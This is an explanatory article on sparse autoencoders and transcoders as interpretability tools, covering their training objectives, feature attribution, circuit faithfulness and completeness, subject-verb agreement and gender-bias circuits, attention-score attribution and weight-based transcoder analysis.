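# Sparse autoencoders and transcoders as tools for explaining model decisions: how faithful and how fine-grained each is

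## Embeddings, features and what an attribution claims

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small networks that researchers train to interpret a larger neural network. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe a network's computations in terms people can follow. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which rarely mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites this list as a sum of a few learned components, called features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A transcoder uses the same kind of features to imitate one step of the model's computation. With either tool, researchers try to explain a single decision of the model by giving each feature an attribution, a number for how much it contributed to the output.

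### Inside a transformer

Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token an embedding, a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of blocks then revises the vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write what one block does to a token's vector x as two additions:

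x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so at any depth the vector is the token's original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and note that many people call it the "embedding". The same word also covers the single vector that some models output to represent a whole text. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied SAEs to vectors of that sort, made from the abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers. The arithmetic below is the same for both kinds of vector.

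Attention heads move information between tokens by reading from one token's residual stream and writing to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get the vector it adds back to the residual stream. The intermediate values are the layer's neurons, which typically number four times the residual stream's dimensions. After the last block, one more matrix turns the residual stream into logits, a score for each possible next token.

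Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a list of the neurons that took part in a decision may not explain it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them along overlapping directions. This works because only a few concepts apply to any one token, so most of the possible interference between them never occurs.

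Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, though, because the features may simply not line up with the neuron axes. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that this can happen even when two features have perpendicular directions. If those directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, although the features do not overlap.

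### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE looks for better axes, and for more of them than the vector has dimensions. It has two parts. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder turns the vector x into a much longer list z:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

The W's are weight matrices, the b's are constant offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The entry zᵢ is the activation of feature i. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

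x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is a direction dᵢ in the space of x, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its activation. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the activations, and it pushes most activations to zero. No one specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should find. People or other language models name each feature afterwards from the texts that activate it.

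An example from Shi and colleagues' survey shows how three features can share two dimensions. The directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are 120 degrees apart. Suppose they represent "French", "legal text" and "question", and the encoder uses the same three directions with every bias at zero. A token that is French at strength 2 has the vector (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the SAE recovers the vector exactly.

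A token that is French at strength 2 and legal at strength 1 has the vector (1.5, 0.87), and the three products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE therefore outputs only French, at 1.5 instead of 2. It misses legal and leaves (0, 0.87) unexplained. If all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel to the zero vector, and no decoder can distinguish that token from a token with none of them.

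The penalty on activations also distorts them by making them too small. For the token that is only French, with λ set to 0.1, an activation at the true strength of 2 gives a penalty of 0.2 and no error. An activation of 1.95 gives a penalty of 0.195 and an error of 0.0025, which is a slightly lower total, so training favours the smaller value. Gao and colleagues remove this bias with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest activations, sets the others to zero, and needs no penalty. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses a third version, JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features rather than the size of their activations.

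A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input.

Researchers grade both tools on sparsity and fidelity. They measure sparsity with L0, the average number of features active on a token. A lower L0 means a shorter explanation. One measure of fidelity is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average vector. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than that guess. Another measure, loss increase, is how much worse the model predicts text when researchers replace the original vector with its reconstruction.

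SAEs with similar FVU can increase the model's loss by different amounts. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same FVU for SAEs on the residual stream as for SAEs on the outputs of attention and MLP layers, but a consistently higher loss increase on the residual stream. They conjecture that one layer's output makes up only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it does limited harm, whereas all later layers depend on the stream itself. Good scores on sparsity and reconstruction do not guarantee sensible features. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space densely with directions, without explaining anything.

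### From features to an attribution

Attribution is simplest where a score depends linearly on the vector: s = r · x, for some fixed readout vector r. The last step of a language model nearly has this form, apart from a rescaling (normalisation) of the vector just before it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the original vector as its reconstruction plus an error term e, which holds whatever the features fail to reproduce. Putting that sum into the readout gives

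s = Σ zᵢ (r · dᵢ) + r · b + r · e

Here b is the decoder's bias. The attribution of feature i is zᵢ (r · dᵢ), its activation times the effect of one unit of activation on the score. The bias contributes the same amount on every input, and the error's contribution, r · e, isn't attributed to any feature. The equation is exact only because the error term includes everything that the features and bias don't capture.

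Suppose we apply the readout (1, 2) to the French legal token above, which gives a score of 3.23. The SAE attributes 1.5 of this to "French" and nothing to "legal text", leaving 1.73 in the error term. The correct shares are 2 for "French" and 1.23 for "legal text". The error makes up only a quarter of the vector's squared length but accounts for more than half of the score, because this readout gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) gives a more extreme example. If a readout multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, equal errors along the two contribute to the squared error of the logits in a ratio of 10,000 to 1, although an SAE's usual training loss weights them equally.

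*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains why a score changed between two inputs when the readout takes the features as its input. The change in the logit is exactly the sum, over the features, of each feature's weight times its change in activation. One can also compute what the readout would have decided if certain features had kept their old values. This changes only the readout's calculation, not the language model's activations, so it isn't evidence of how the model would have behaved.

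Most features are further from the output, with nonlinear layers in between. An attribution for one of these features is a claim about how much the output would change if one changed the feature and ran the rest of the model. Marks and colleagues use the example of a model choosing between "is" and "are" after "The teacher". They replace one internal value with the value it takes after "The teachers", and record how much the model's score for one verb over the other changes. Repeating this for every feature would take too much compute, so they use gradients to estimate each result as the change in activation times the slope of the score. This estimate has the same form as the linear formula, but it is accurate only to the extent that the slope stays constant over the change.

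A feature can be active whenever a behaviour occurs without causing it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) switched off single features in four model-SAE pairs. When this had any effect, gradient-based attribution predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases. A linear probe, a simple classifier that learns which features accompany the behaviour, predicted it correctly in only 17 to 35 percent of cases, less often than random guessing would.

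### Three meanings of "faithful"

Papers in this field call an explanation faithful in three senses, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

One sense of faithfulness is whether the model still makes the same predictions with the substitute in place. The increase in loss measures this, as does the KL divergence, which compares the full set of probabilities the model assigns before and after the swap.

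Circuit faithfulness concerns a selection. A circuit is a small set of features, with the connections among them, that a researcher singles out as responsible for some behaviour. To test it, Marks and colleagues fix everything outside the circuit at its average value and compute

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a score for the behaviour, C the circuit, M the whole model, and ∅ the model with everything fixed at its average. If the whole model prefers the correct verb by 4 units, the circuit alone by 3, and the fully averaged model by 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. The researcher also has to decide whether error terms may belong to the circuit, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

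A substitute is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its output by the same steps as the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by different procedures. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds a copy of a model in which transcoders replace the MLP layers, then adds back the transcoders' errors on one prompt. On that prompt the copy matches the original exactly, by construction, but the paper states that this does not guarantee the same mechanisms. Testing whether the mechanisms match requires disturbing both and comparing how they react. Shi and colleagues similarly consider an explanation mechanistically faithful if it predicts the effects of changes that it was not fitted to.

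Olah considers the worry more serious for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE describes what a vector contains. If its features are understandable and add up to the vector, the description may be awkward for tracing computation but will not be misleading. A transcoder replaces the computation, and can produce the right output by the wrong mechanism.

Researchers disagree about which units attributions should be assigned to. Marks and colleagues consider SAE features sufficient if the error terms are included. Dunefsky and colleagues prefer transcoders, because the link between an SAE feature before an MLP layer and one after it changes with every input, while transcoder features connect through fixed weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) supports this preference with a test on a model whose true units are known, in which a transcoder recovered those units more closely than an SAE did. Arora,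 Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain MLP neurons form circuits as small and as faithful as those made of SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In their tests, the most active neurons, after a small trained correction, preserved a model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though the transcoders had lower FVU.

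## The case for attribution through sparse autoencoders

Attaching an SAE to a model need not change anything the model computes. A researcher can write a vector as the sum of its features, the decoder's bias and the error term, pass that sum to the next layer, and get the same output as before. An attribution to a feature is then a claim about the original model, and the researcher can check it by changing the feature and running the model again. Marks and colleagues used this idea to develop a method for explaining a behaviour from input to output. They call the resulting explanations sparse feature circuits.

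### How to build a sparse feature circuit

Marks and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small research model with six blocks, and to Gemma 2 2B, which has about thirty times as many parameters. They attached an SAE to every attention layer, to every MLP layer, and to the residual stream after every block. They trained the Pythia SAEs themselves and took the Gemma ones from Gemma Scope. At each site they rewrite the model's vector x as

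x ← Σ zᵢ dᵢ + b + e

The right-hand side equals x, but each activation zᵢ and each error e is now a separate quantity that we can change or take a gradient with respect to. Each of these quantities, at a particular token, is a node. Since the error is also a node, what the features miss stays visible.

The next step is to measure how much each node matters. Take the pair "The teacher" (clean) and "The teachers" (patch) again, and let m be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The indirect effect of a node a is

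IE(a) = m(clean input, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean input)

where a_patch is the value the node takes on the patch input. Exact effects would take one run of the model per node, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which reuses this set-up with residual-stream SAEs, counts between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example whose activations differ between the two inputs. The cheapest estimate is the gradient-based one described earlier, called attribution patching:

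IE_atp(a) = ∇ₐm(a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

The linear approximation needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the slopes for all nodes at once. For a feature, the slope is ∇ₓm · dᵢ.

A slope at a single point can be badly wrong. Suppose m depends on a feature through ReLU(a − 1), and the feature's activation goes from 0 to 2. The true effect is 1, but the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching gives 0. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope over N points on the way between the two values:

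IE_ig(a) = (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm(α a_clean + (1 − α) a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

With N = 10, α takes the values 0, 0.1, and so on up to 0.9. In the example, five of the ten points lie above 1, where the slope is 1, and the other five contribute nothing. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect. This method takes more computation, and the amount grows with N and the depth of the model. When Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs, attribution patching was mostly accurate but underestimated the effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used it in their main experiments.

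They average each node's estimated effect over the dataset and keep the nodes whose effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold. Then they draw edges. For an upstream node u and a downstream node d, the weight of the edge is

IE(u → d) = ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean)

They hold all nodes between u and d fixed when computing the middle slope, so the edge leaves out any influence that travels through those nodes. A second threshold removes weak edges. For data without natural pairs, such as a single text that a classifier has labelled, they use zero in place of a_patch.

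Two scores then grade the circuit. One is circuit faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that the circuit C preserves on its own. The other applies the same formula to the rest of the model:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M∖C is the whole model M with the circuit's nodes fixed at their averages, and ∅ is again the model with everything fixed at its average. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness, despite its name, is 0. If the whole model prefers the correct verb by 4 units, the fully averaged model by 0, and the model without the circuit by 1, then completeness is 0.25, and the nodes the circuit missed can produce a quarter of the behaviour by themselves. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out nodes that push towards the wrong verb.

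### Subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence in which the verb has to agree with its subject. The simplest is "The parents", followed by "is" or "are". The others involve a relative clause or a prepositional phrase, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer noun, "managers". They scored each circuit on sentences they had not used to find it. They excluded the first third of the circuit from the scoring because early nodes tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different ones.

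In Pythia-70M, about 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while the same procedure run on neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. In Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding numbers were 500 features and 50,000 neurons. The completeness scores also favoured features. Fixing only a few feature nodes at their averages eliminated the models' performance, whereas it took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

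The node counts make the features look better than they are, though, because an error node counts as one node but is a vector of 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, whereas a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, so they also scored circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers did moderate damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited faithfulness no matter how many features were added.

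This is unsurprising given the quality of the individual SAEs. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction at a single layer of Pythia raised the model's loss by 0.24 to 0.58, compared with 0.06 to 0.15 for an MLP output and 0.01 to 0.05 for an attention output. An early version of the paper reported that the errors made up only 1 to 15 percent of the variance, so a small remainder can matter a lot to the behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe the remainder as containing systematic omissions, so it isn't just noise. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two scores on a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, and leaves out the reconstruction errors when comparing its circuits with those of Marks and colleagues.

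This objection applies less to the completeness result. Performance collapsed even when every error term was kept, so the error terms were not enough to produce the behaviour without the features.

The neuron side of the comparison also has a problem, because Marks and colleagues count any coordinate of a vector as a neuron, even in the residual stream, where no nonlinear function gives the individual axes a special role. Arora and colleagues get much smaller circuits from the neurons inside MLP layers.

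A circuit explains a model's decision only if people can understand it. For sentences with a relative clause before the verb, Marks and colleagues set the threshold high enough to label every node by hand, which left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb form. Features that detect the clause's boundaries help carry the subject's grammatical number to the last word, where the model chooses the verb. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase except on a singular noun inside it. More than 85 percent of the features in these circuits also appear in the circuits for prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars"), so the explanation isn't specific to one sentence template.

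Both of these circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the part of the mechanism that people have read reproduces about a fifth of the models' preference for the right verb. This is consistent with about 100 nodes accounting for most of the behaviour, because that figure is an average over four sentence types and the 86-node circuit covers only one of them. But it is risky to infer the faithfulness of one circuit from the size of another.

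Marks and colleagues also asked people to rate the interpretability of Pythia's features and neurons from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8 and random neurons 32.6. Features with large effects on agreement averaged 62.3, while the neurons with the largest effects averaged 30.2. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and a broader group might have given more varied ratings. They tended to describe features by topic ("text about politics") and overlook grammar ("plural nouns"), which is a weakness in a study of grammatical features.

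### Finding and removing a classifier's reliance on gender

The agreement circuits explain something the models do correctly, but a more practical use of attribution is to find out that a model makes its decisions for a bad reason. Marks and colleagues tried this with *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on the average of a model's residual-stream vectors to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels fit gender as well as they fit profession. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier trained on Pythia's vectors got the profession right 61.9 percent of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time.

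To find out why, they computed a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's accuracy on the biased data. They looked at the texts that activate each feature and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession. One of these responds to female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née". One feature they kept responds to "RN" and "nurse". They set the 55 features to zero, and afterwards retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those features still off. They call the procedure SHIFT. The table gives the accuracies on the balanced test set in percent. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

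| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
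| Neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

According to the attributions, gender features were driving the decisions, and removing those features changed the decisions accordingly. Removing the same number of random features had no effect. Removing neurons worked much worse, even though Marks and colleagues chose which ones to remove using the balanced labels, which SHIFT never uses. In Gemma, it made the classifier worse than before. The neurons most involved in gender were also useful for recognising the profession, so removing them damaged that ability too.

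A baseline without SAEs also worked. It represents each biography by its similarity to 20 chosen keywords, and with Gemma it reached 90.2 percent on profession, well above SHIFT before retraining but below it afterwards.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task is too easy. Of the 55 features removed from Pythia, 10 belong to the SAE on the token embeddings, before the first block, so they can respond only to individual tokens. Removing just those 10 gives 85.6 percent accuracy on profession and 72.3 percent for the worst group, nearly as good as removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gives 84 and 58.5 percent. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a classifier on an early layer gives 93.7 percent accuracy without any SAE.

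This supports the attributions in one way, because it independently confirms that gendered words were the source of the bias. But anyone who suspected a gender bias could have found those words without an SAE. The experiment doesn't show whether the method also finds causes that are not visible in the text, such as a concept the model computes from a whole passage. The post suggests harder tests of SHIFT, such as using it to improve a classifier that detects deception, and doesn't conclude that it is a bad method.

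### Describing a vector instead of replacing a computation

SAEs are appealing partly because they work almost anywhere in a model. Training one takes only a large sample of vectors, which can come from the residual stream, an attention layer or an MLP layer. Researchers also don't have to guess the mechanism in advance. Marks and colleagues grouped passages by what happens inside Pythia-70M when it predicts the next word, and automatically produced circuits for thousands of these groups. In one group, where the next word is always "to", the circuit revealed two separate mechanisms, one for words that can directly precede an infinitive ("are asked to") and one for objects that come in between ("direct the user to"). Marks and colleagues consider how to evaluate circuits found this way an open problem. Using SAEs at so many sites also takes a lot of compute, and *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit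 Finding to Gemma 9B* reports significant difficulties in scaling the method beyond Gemma 2 2B.

A deeper argument is that the original model still does all the computing. When researchers set a feature to zero, the model's own weights determine what happens next. A poor SAE will produce unreadable features or large error nodes, but it doesn't replace the model's mechanism with a different one. Researchers can also partly see when an SAE is poor. Marks and colleagues noticed that errors accounted for a smaller share of the effect in circuits built with better SAEs.

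This is the reason behind Olah's view that SAEs are less likely to mislead than transcoders: "When one models representation, much can be forgiven."

I think that this argument is stronger for nodes than for edges.

A node's effect on the output depends only on the feature's direction and the original model. An edge is a claim that one feature changed another, but whether the later feature is active depends on its SAE's encoder, which is not part of the original model. The slopes along edges also vary between inputs, which is a main argument for transcoders.

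Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how large the errors in such edges can be. The main experiments use TopK SAEs on consecutive layers of small Pythia models. In Pythia-70M, the SAEs keep the 16 highest-scoring of 32,768 features. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. A gradient-based graph holds the set of active features fixed, so it misses every feature that enters or leaves the top 16. On one pair of layers, its median error was 0.739 times the size of the true change, where predicting no change would score 1. Li then added the predicted change to the score of every feature, active or not, and selected the top 16 again, which reduced the error to 0.121.

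On subject-verb agreement, the corrected graph predicted the model's behaviour less well than the uncorrected one. When a feature enters or leaves the top 16, its activation jumps even if the model's own vector has moved only a little, and these jumps add up to a larger change than the vector's. Li tested the output on only one task and one pair of SAEs, but the result fits the distinction between nodes and edges, since a graph can be wrong about which features respond and still predict the output fairly well. The problem is also much smaller for ReLU SAEs, which Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia, because a ReLU feature switches on gradually from zero. In the ReLU pair that Li tested, features that switched on or off made up only 5 percent of the squared change, compared with 73 to 84 percent for the public TopK pairs.

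### Explaining where attention heads look

Attention is where the ability to describe the residual stream pays off most clearly. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and the scores determine how much information the head takes from each token. In the standard design, the score between the current token's vector x_q (the query side) and another token's vector x_k (the key side) is x_qᵀ W x_k, with a fixed matrix W for each head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, substitute the SAE's sum for both vectors:

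score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + terms with biases and errors

Here i runs over the features of the current token and j over those of the other token. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the sum of these terms and the bias and error terms is exactly the score. Kamath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic call this QK attribution, after "query" and "key".

Attribution graphs built from transcoders treat the attention scores as given. Such a graph can show that information came from a certain token, but not why the attention head attended to that token. Researchers, some of whom had earlier helped build such graphs, write that this omission makes the graph useless for many prompts.

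Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which attention heads carry each edge. Between two features several layers apart, the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. They therefore used residual-stream SAEs at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and each route along it passes through at most one head. They also tried adding SAEs on attention outputs to a transcoder graph, and replacing the attention layers with a transcoder-like network, but in both cases errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. With residual-stream SAEs, however, attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt at hand.

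In one of their examples, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The transcoder graph showed only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". QK attribution showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

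In another example, the model has to answer yes or no when asked if the colour of a banana is yellow. One group of attention heads attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another group when it doesn't. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of the first group and lowers those of the second, and "red" does the opposite. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare, but they found no clear evidence of that. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side of these two groups of heads only, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to help it check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

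The method explains a head's attention scores before the softmax, so it doesn't fully explain why the head chose one token over another. Error terms also limit the method. When asked in a multiple-choice question when World War II ended, the model attends to the right option because "correct answer" features are active on 1945. Kamath and colleagues traced these features partly to others about 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes obscured the inputs from the other tokens, and they could not determine in more detail how the model identified the correct answer.

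## The case for transcoders

The slopes along the edges of a sparse feature circuit vary between inputs, so an attribution computed on one prompt explains only that prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues use transcoders to split an attribution into two factors, one that changes with the input and one that comes from the weights. A researcher can compute the second factor once and reuse it on every input.

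### Why SAE attributions change with the input

Suppose an MLP layer has a single neuron that computes ReLU(u − v), where u and v are the activations of two SAE features before the layer. An SAE feature after the layer copies the neuron's output. On an input with u = 3 and v = 1, the output is 2, and a small increase in u raises it by the same amount, so the slope is 1. On an input with u = 1 and v = 3, the output and the slope are both 0, because u affects the output only when it exceeds v.

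A gradient-based attribution gives u full weight on the first input and none on the second. Each attribution is right for its own input, but you can't infer the rule from either. Averaging over a dataset, as Marks and colleagues do, doesn't help either, because the average slope of 0.5 is wrong for both inputs.

With one neuron we could just read the rule off the weights. In a real layer, the slope of a later feature's encoder score with respect to an earlier feature's activation is

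Σₙ (fⱼ · oₙ) gₙ(x) (wₙ · dᵢ)

The sum runs over the layer's neurons. The vectors wₙ and oₙ are the input and output weights of neuron n, dᵢ is the earlier feature's decoder direction, and fⱼ is the later feature's encoder vector. Only gₙ(x), the slope of the neuron's nonlinear function, depends on the input. But each neuron has its own slope, and an SAE feature typically involves many neurons. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 language model that Dunefsky and colleagues study most closely, has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. A general description of the link between two SAE features would have to cover how all these slopes vary together.

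### What a transcoder computes

A transcoder takes the vector x that enters an MLP layer and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Its training loss is

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder's formulas match those of an SAE, except that the target is MLP(x) instead of x. Each feature works like a neuron. It takes the dot product of x with its encoder vector (a row of W_enc), adds a bias, applies ReLU, and uses the result to scale its decoder vector (a column of W_dec). A transcoder is therefore a much wider MLP layer, trained to keep most of its units at zero on any one token. The transcoders for GPT-2 Small have 24,576 features per layer.

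Researchers had discussed transcoders before anyone used them for circuits, and two groups developed the idea at about the same time. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines transcoders with SAEs to make paths through MLP layers, and through the part of attention that copies information between tokens, strictly linear. Researchers can then compute a node's effect along those paths without a gradient approximation.

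Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders trade off sparsity against loss at least as well as SAEs do, even though transcoders have a harder task. To compare readability, they took 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the same layer's output, and rated them without knowing which tool each came from. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features to be interpretable. Chance could easily produce a gap of three in samples of this size, so the result suggests that the two are about equally readable.

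### Splitting an attribution in two

Consider a feature j in a later layer's transcoder. Before the ReLU, its value is

pⱼ = fⱼ · x + bⱼ

where fⱼ is its encoder vector. This value is called the pre-activation. Leaving aside normalisation for now, x is the residual stream, a sum that includes the output of an earlier MLP layer. Put the earlier transcoder's output in its place, and that layer's share of pⱼ becomes

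fⱼ · (Σ zᵢ dᵢ + b_dec) = Σ zᵢ (dᵢ · fⱼ) + fⱼ · b_dec

So the contribution of earlier feature i to later feature j is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · fⱼ)

The activation zᵢ is the input-dependent term. The weight dᵢ · fⱼ is the input-invariant term, because both vectors stay fixed after training. The neurons' slopes no longer appear, because the transcoder has replaced the neurons.

For example, suppose the later feature has encoder vector (1, 2) and a bias of −1. Earlier feature A has decoder vector (1, 0.5), so its weight is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Earlier feature B has decoder vector (1, −1), so its weight is 1 − 2 = −1. The table omits everything else in the residual stream.

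| | Weight | Activation, input 1 | Contribution, input 1 | Activation, input 2 | Contribution, input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Feature B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Bias | | | −1 | | −1 |
| Pre-activation of the later feature | | | 4 | | −2 |
| Activation of the later feature | | | 4 | | 0 |

The weights are the same on both inputs, so someone who knows them can say that A promotes the later feature and B suppresses it half as strongly, and predict the result for any other pair of activations.

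On the second input, A contributes 2 to the later feature, which stays off. Raising A's activation by 1 would bring the pre-activation up to 0, leaving the feature inactive. On the first input, the same change would raise the later feature's activation from 4 to 6. The effect on the activation therefore still depends on the input, and the formula is exact only for the pre-activation. For this reason, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines its attributions as effects on the pre-activation. Each feature still has a nonlinearity, but it is a single ReLU in a known place, whereas the SAE feature depended on thousands of neurons.

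*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same dot products to explain image models, but its transcoders have a TopK encoder, which keeps only the 1,024 features with the highest pre-activations. Whether a feature is active therefore also depends on the pre-activations of other features, which the dot product contains no information about.

The derivation also ignored two things that happen between the layers. Transformers normalise the vector before each MLP layer, which rescales it by an amount that depends on the input. Attention heads may also carry a feature's effect from one token to another. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the scale and the attention scores as constants, fixed at the values they have on the prompt. For a head that attends from token t to an earlier token s, the contribution to feature j is the attention score times

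(W_OVᵀ fⱼ) · x_s

where W_OV is the head's fixed matrix for copying information and x_s is the earlier token's vector before the attention layer. If the head gives that token a score of 0.5, half of the product arrives. Why the score was 0.5 remains unexplained, and this is the gap that Kamath and colleagues fill with QK attribution.

When the path between two features passes through attention, the link between them varies with the input. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, write the general contribution as zᵢ (dᵢ · J fⱼ), where the matrix J contains everything between the two features, with attention and normalisation fixed for the given prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to the image generator FLUX.1, notes that the weight is fixed only along paths that run entirely through MLPs, so its graphs remain specific to a prompt. The objection to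 SAE attributions therefore applies in part to transcoders, although attention patterns are much easier to record than the slopes of thousands of neurons.

A more basic limit is that the calculation replaces the MLP layer's output with the transcoder's, so the contributions leave out any error the transcoder makes. The weight of 2 between A and the later feature therefore describes two transcoders rather than the model's own neurons.

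### What the weights reveal without a prompt

Because the weights are fixed, a researcher can study a feature without running the model. They can take the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with every decoder vector in an earlier transcoder, then rank the earlier features by how much each would contribute to the feature's input per unit of activation. Taking the dot product with every token embedding in the vocabulary instead gives a score for how much each token would directly activate the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call these scores a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens are endings of Slavic surnames such as "kowski" and "owicz".

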